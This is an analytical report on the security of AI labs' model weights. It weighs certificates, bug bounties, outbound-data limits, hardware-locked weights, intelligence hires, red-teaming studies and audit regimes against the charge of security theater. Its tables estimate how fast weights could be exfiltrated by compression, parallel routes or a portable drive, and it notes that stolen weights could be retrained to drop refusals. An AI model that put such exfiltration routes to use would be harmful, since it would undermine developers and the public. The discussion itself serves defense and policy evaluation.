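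Self-attestation can miss serious weaknesses. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until auditors checked a sample in 2019 and found that contractors lacked basics such as two-step logins. The US health department found widespread violations when it began auditing organizations that had been assessing themselves. These cases show that a company can be certified and still have the weaknesses that certification is supposed to rule out. They don't show that certificates are useless, because nobody compared the certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

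A certificate becomes security theater when people think it covers more than it does. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026), whose firm sells security assessments, describes an evaluator who agrees to examine only part of a developer's system and issues a favorable report, which customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole. She welcomes a new scheme that combines SOC 2 with technical tests of AI agents and repeats the tests every quarter. That would improve retesting, but tests of how an agent behaves don't show whether someone could steal the model behind it.

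A promise with no defined standard, such as OpenAI's claim to have "sufficiently minimized" the risks, is weaker than a certificate because no auditor could find that the company had broken it. Some of this vagueness is excusable because the industry has no agreed technical standard for AI security. Mitch and colleagues found that companies draw on a mix of existing standards.

A standard can be specific and still let a company choose its own methods. Mitch and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring developers to prevent sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering their model weights. Testers could then try to disprove a company's claim that it meets this requirement. A vague promise does the most harm when a company uses it to justify releasing a model that would be dangerous if stolen.

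### Invitation-only releases and bug bounties

Offering a model only to chosen organizations reduces the number of people who can misuse it. The restriction does little to protect the weights, which usually stay on the developer's servers either way. Each partner's employees and contractors might also give someone else access, as happened with Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day it was announced.

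An invitation-only release becomes security theater when a list of famous partners reassures the public but nobody checks who is using the partners' accounts. A developer could test its monitoring by arranging for someone at a partner company to share a login with an unapproved colleague, then timing how long the sharing takes to detect. The developer loses sales by restricting access, which suggests that the restriction isn't only for show, although presenting a model as too dangerous to sell freely is also good advertising.

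Bug bounties do better on several of the questions. They bring in outsiders who want to find a flaw, and the report goes to the company that can fix it. But responsible researchers stop when they reach sensitive data, as Hacktron did at OpenAI, so they don't test any protections beyond that point. A government that wanted a company's secrets might also pay far more than the bounty.

A company would be misusing its bounty program if it cited a quiet month as evidence of good security.

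### Limits on outbound data

A limit on how fast data can leave a building is meant to slow an intruder who is already in the network and wants to copy the model weights. It is nearly invisible to the public and inconvenient for researchers, so a company has little reason to adopt it for show.

One terabyte is a million megabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy a one-terabyte file. How much this helps depends on whether anyone is watching and whether the thief has another way out. Suppose the developer's staff have a 10 percent chance each day of noticing the copying, whichever method the thief uses. The chance that they notice before he finishes is

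1 − 0.9^(number of days).

The table compares four ways to take the same model. The speeds, the number of routes and the daily chance of detection are invented.

| How the thief copies the weights | Time needed | Chance that someone notices in time |
|---|---|---|
| One route at 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 70% |
| One route, with the file compressed to a quarter of its size | 2.9 days | 26% |
| Ten routes, each at 1 MB per second | 28 hours | 11% |
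| A portable drive with no limit, at 200 MB per second | 83 minutes | Under 1% |

Compression is realistic because engineers routinely store a model's numbers with fewer digits, which makes the file smaller and the model slightly worse. A thief would probably accept the loss in quality. The ten routes could be ten machines, each with its own limit, if nobody adds up their traffic.

The limit therefore works well only if it applies to every route out, including a portable drive in someone's pocket. If nobody is watching, it only delays the theft by 11.6 days. A developer that advertises the speed limit without mentioning the other routes or the monitoring may be reassuring people without good reason.

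### Weights that open only on approved chips

Some customers want to run a developer's model on their own machines. Once the weights leave, the developer's only protection is usually a contract. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that runs AI programs inside hardware that hides them from the machine's operator, released an open standard for this situation, the Weight Custody Manifest. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains how it works.

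The developer sends the weights encrypted. To open them, the customer's machine must first request a single-use challenge from a program called a key broker. The machine's processor, and its AI chip if the developer requires it, then produces signed evidence that ties the challenge to the exact software running on the machine. The broker checks that the signatures are genuine, recent and unrevoked. It sends the decryption key only if everything matches, in a form that only that software can open. The developer can also withdraw access later.

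OPAQUE's public demonstration runs the broker and the customer's software in one ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. OPAQUE also published 91 automated checks, but these use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the AI chip. According to Pogorelec, passing them confirms that the code's logic works as written. The checks don't establish that an actual chip would keep a customer's key secure.

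OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 chip and on AMD and Intel servers. That is better evidence, though it is the company's own account, and it doesn't show that the broker would refuse the key to an untrustworthy machine, only that a trustworthy one can get it. The broker also can't detect forged evidence if an attacker has signed it with a key extracted from the hardware, because the signature is valid. Researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips, and OPAQUE acknowledges them. This limit matters a great deal because the scheme is meant to protect the model from the customer, who may have the machine in his own building.

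This defense has a clear purpose but is unfinished, and OPAQUE calls it a developer preview. It would become security theater if a developer cited the 91 passed checks as evidence that its weights were safe in a customer's hands. An independent test would give skilled people a real machine and several months to try to extract the key.

### Hiring from the intelligence services

AI companies have also been hiring former intelligence and counterintelligence officers, according to a Financial Times investigation from November summarized in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, and its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Its board includes Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led the National Security Agency (NSA). Anthropic has hired from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that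 involve monitoring its own staff, and its national security advisory council includes a former senator and a former deputy director of the CIA. OpenAI has put up turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices, and Meta keeps most employees out of the building where its most advanced AI team works.

These measures are aimed at a more clearly defined attacker than most. The threat is also real, since Anthropic told investors that people had applied for jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to do so.

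A former intelligence officer might stop a theft if the job includes the power to examine access records, question employees and cancel logins. An advisory council can't do that, although its members may help the company get warnings from the government. Staff monitoring could repeat the mistake of SPOT, the TSA's behavior detection program, if investigators judged employees by how nervous they looked instead of by which files they copied.

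A company could test its vetting by sending applicants with false identities through its hiring process and counting how many get offers. No AI developer has published such a count. Until one does, the impressive résumés of its security staff are evidence that it takes spying seriously, but not of how many spies it would catch.

### Red-teaming: answers and weights

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examines whether red-teaming is security theater, drawing on 104 research papers and six public exercises. Five of the exercises tested models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and the other took place at DEF CON, a hacker conference.

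The exercises varied so much that a reader could learn little about one from the name "red-teaming". Some experts worked for six or seven months before a model's release, while paid volunteers and conference visitors typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task. Some of the testers with little time kept provoking the same easy kind of bad answer and left harder risks untested. Companies often set goals as broad as finding "harmful" behavior, so it was hard to tell which attackers the testers were imitating.

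Every exercise found problems, but none led a company to withhold its model. The companies often didn't explain what they had fixed, and outsiders couldn't tell whether the problems remained. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest may keep an internal team from ever recommending against a release, while an outside team may recommend against it but lack the power to stop it. They warn that red-teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company reassures people by saying it red-teamed its model.

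They think that treating red-teaming as a cure for every risk comes close to security theater, but they accept that companies may use it well in private. In all six cases, red-teaming also revealed harmful behavior that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. They end with questions for future exercises, such as whether the testers' resources match a real attacker's, who is responsible for fixing the problems, and how anyone will know whether the fixes worked.

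Some practices have improved since. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes exercises at Microsoft that imitate real attacks on a complete product instead of questioning a model in isolation. By April 2026, Anthropic was willing to limit the release of Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it. But *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that most exercises still focus too narrowly on technical flaws in the models.

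Most red-teaming tests a model's answers rather than the defenses around its weights. Testers usually type requests and see whether the model gives a dangerous reply. To test the defenses, they would try to take a copy of the weights. A model might refuse every dangerous request while its weights sit on a badly protected server. Anyone who stole them could retrain the model to stop refusing, and the good test results would no longer apply. Customers who read about months of red-teaming before a release should therefore not conclude that the weights are safe.

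### What twenty failed attempts prove

A developer can test the defenses around its model weights without putting a real model at risk. It could place a dummy file of the same size on the same servers and challenge an outside team to steal it, much as airport testers try to carry a fake bomb through screening.

Suppose the team tries 20 times and fails every time. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance of 20 straight failures is (1 − p)^20. The highest value of p that still gives such a result at least a 5 percent chance is

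1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139.

At 95 percent confidence, the attackers' true success rate could be as high as about 14 percent. At that rate, a thief with five tries would get in more often than not. Lowering the upper limit below 5 percent would take 59 failed attempts in a row, and lowering it below 1 percent would take 299.

As with the airport tests, similar attempts provide less evidence than the same number of varied ones. Developers also keep adding machines and changing software, so last year's failed attacks are weaker evidence about this year's system. The results apply only to attackers like the testers. If the team had a month and a small budget, its failure is little evidence about what an intelligence agency could do in several years.

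Twenty failed break-in attempts are still far better evidence than no test, and even one success would be useful, because the developer would learn which route to close. The test would become theater if the developer announced that nobody got in but left out how many times the testers tried, what they knew and which methods they had agreed not to use.

### Audits by promise and by law

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary, one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the findings and make sure the company fixes any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*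 (2026) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, who wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" that the technology would work as intended. He wrote this before any auditor could have reported under the accord.

The board committee is a good feature because the findings would reach people who can order a fix. The accord's other terms are loose. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Desai objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules, but her objection is correct.

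The auditor's task is also narrow, because he only has to assess whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and a weak control can do that. The TSA tests that checked only whether officers followed procedures had the same limitation. The promised controls concern what models can do and whether they hack into other systems, but don't mention the theft of weights.

Legal duties are only beginning to appear. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, several states have passed laws on transparency plans and the reporting of critical incidents, and Illinois requires safety audits. In October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors, which may answer part of Desai's objection. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would include independent third-party evaluation. A safety audit may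 examine how a model behaves without examining who could steal it, so these laws will help protect weights only if the laws or the auditors include weights in the audit's scope.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. A voluntary standard may not be enough anyway. The American electricity industry relied on one for years, but some companies didn't fully follow it, and in 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalize violators.

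### RAND's compliance models

Mitch and colleagues describe four ways to get AI developers to meet security standards. They rate each on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies are to comply, and how little it burdens the industry. The last column of the table shows the third rating as the size of that burden instead.

| Model | Who takes part | Main checks | Security | Compliance | Burden |
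|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by the government | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, incident reports, government attempts to break in | High | High | High |
| Authorization for federal use | Developers who want government customers | Outside audits, regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Volunteers | Outside audits, regular scans | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
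| Self-regulation with government help | Volunteers | Whatever each company chooses | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are informed judgments. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on how secure companies are under existing systems to conclude which kind of system works best, and they interviewed relatively few current employees of AI companies.

The strictest approach would require a new law. A regulator would sort developers by how much computing power they used to train their models, which is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. Developers in the top group would have to defend against attacks by states, and the NSA or the government's cybersecurity agency, which already test defense contractors for free, could try to break in. Companies would report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that failed an audit would get a plan with deadlines, such as 30 days to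 fix a critical weakness, and the regulator would check its progress every month. If it didn't comply, it could face fines of $10 million or more, or an order to stop training a model.

Those deadlines address a problem that GAO found at the TSA, whose process for fixing weaknesses had no deadlines. The main argument against the strictest model is that it could slow American developers while foreign competitors face no such rules, and that small companies might not be able to afford it. The regulator might also lack staff. The number of health department investigators working on data breaches fell by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose substantially.

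### The missing inspector general

Inspector General John Roth's office was outside the TSA, tested airport screening without warning, and reported to Congress. An auditor under the White House accord works for the company it audits, probably has to agree with the company on what to examine, and reports to the company's board, which doesn't have to tell Congress or the public anything.

An inspector general doesn't guarantee better security. Roth could recommend changes but not order them, and his office still found weaknesses two years later. But members of Congress could question him, and he could contradict the head of the TSA at the same hearing. No official can currently tell Congress how often testers have got a model's weights out of a developer's building.

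RAND's government-enforced model comes closest to filling the gap, because government testers would report to a regulator that could order repairs. But the proposal doesn't require the tests to be unannounced, and a security team that knows the date can put its best people on duty. Surprise tests would be feasible if the testers told a few executives beforehand, as the TSA's testers do at airports, so that nobody shuts down a data center over a fake intrusion.

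### Secrecy, visibility and untested defenses

AI companies could show test results privately to a regulator or a congressional committee, then publish them after fixing the problems, as they do with many software flaws. This would reduce the risk that publishing results helps attackers, an objection that the TSA's defenders raise and the companies' defenders can raise too.

RAND's strictest model includes an annual report that combines the companies' results without naming them. This works less well with a handful of developers than with thousands of hospitals, because readers may guess which company did badly. A private report to an official who can demand a fix is more useful than a public one that reveals nothing.

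Another objection is that visible measures can also work. A turnstile stops people without a badge, and a spy who knows that a company checks identities carefully may apply somewhere else. Showing off a measure therefore doesn't make it useless. It helps to ask who has to see the measure for it to work. Strict vetting deters only spies who know about it. A certificate is for customers and regulators and doesn't itself stop a thief, though the controls behind it may.

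The strongest objection is that an untested measure may still be useful. Encrypting the weights or requiring a second person's approval makes engineering sense even before anyone has tested these controls. A company that waited for proof before installing each control would be less secure than one that installed them all and tested them later.

This objection justifies using untested controls, but not taking a greater risk because of them. If a company releases a model that it admits would be dangerous in the wrong hands because it says the weights are secure, the security has to be good enough to support that decision. Testing would cost little compared with building the model. A company that can afford the test and knows how to run it, but still declines, is asking the public to accept that risk on trust.
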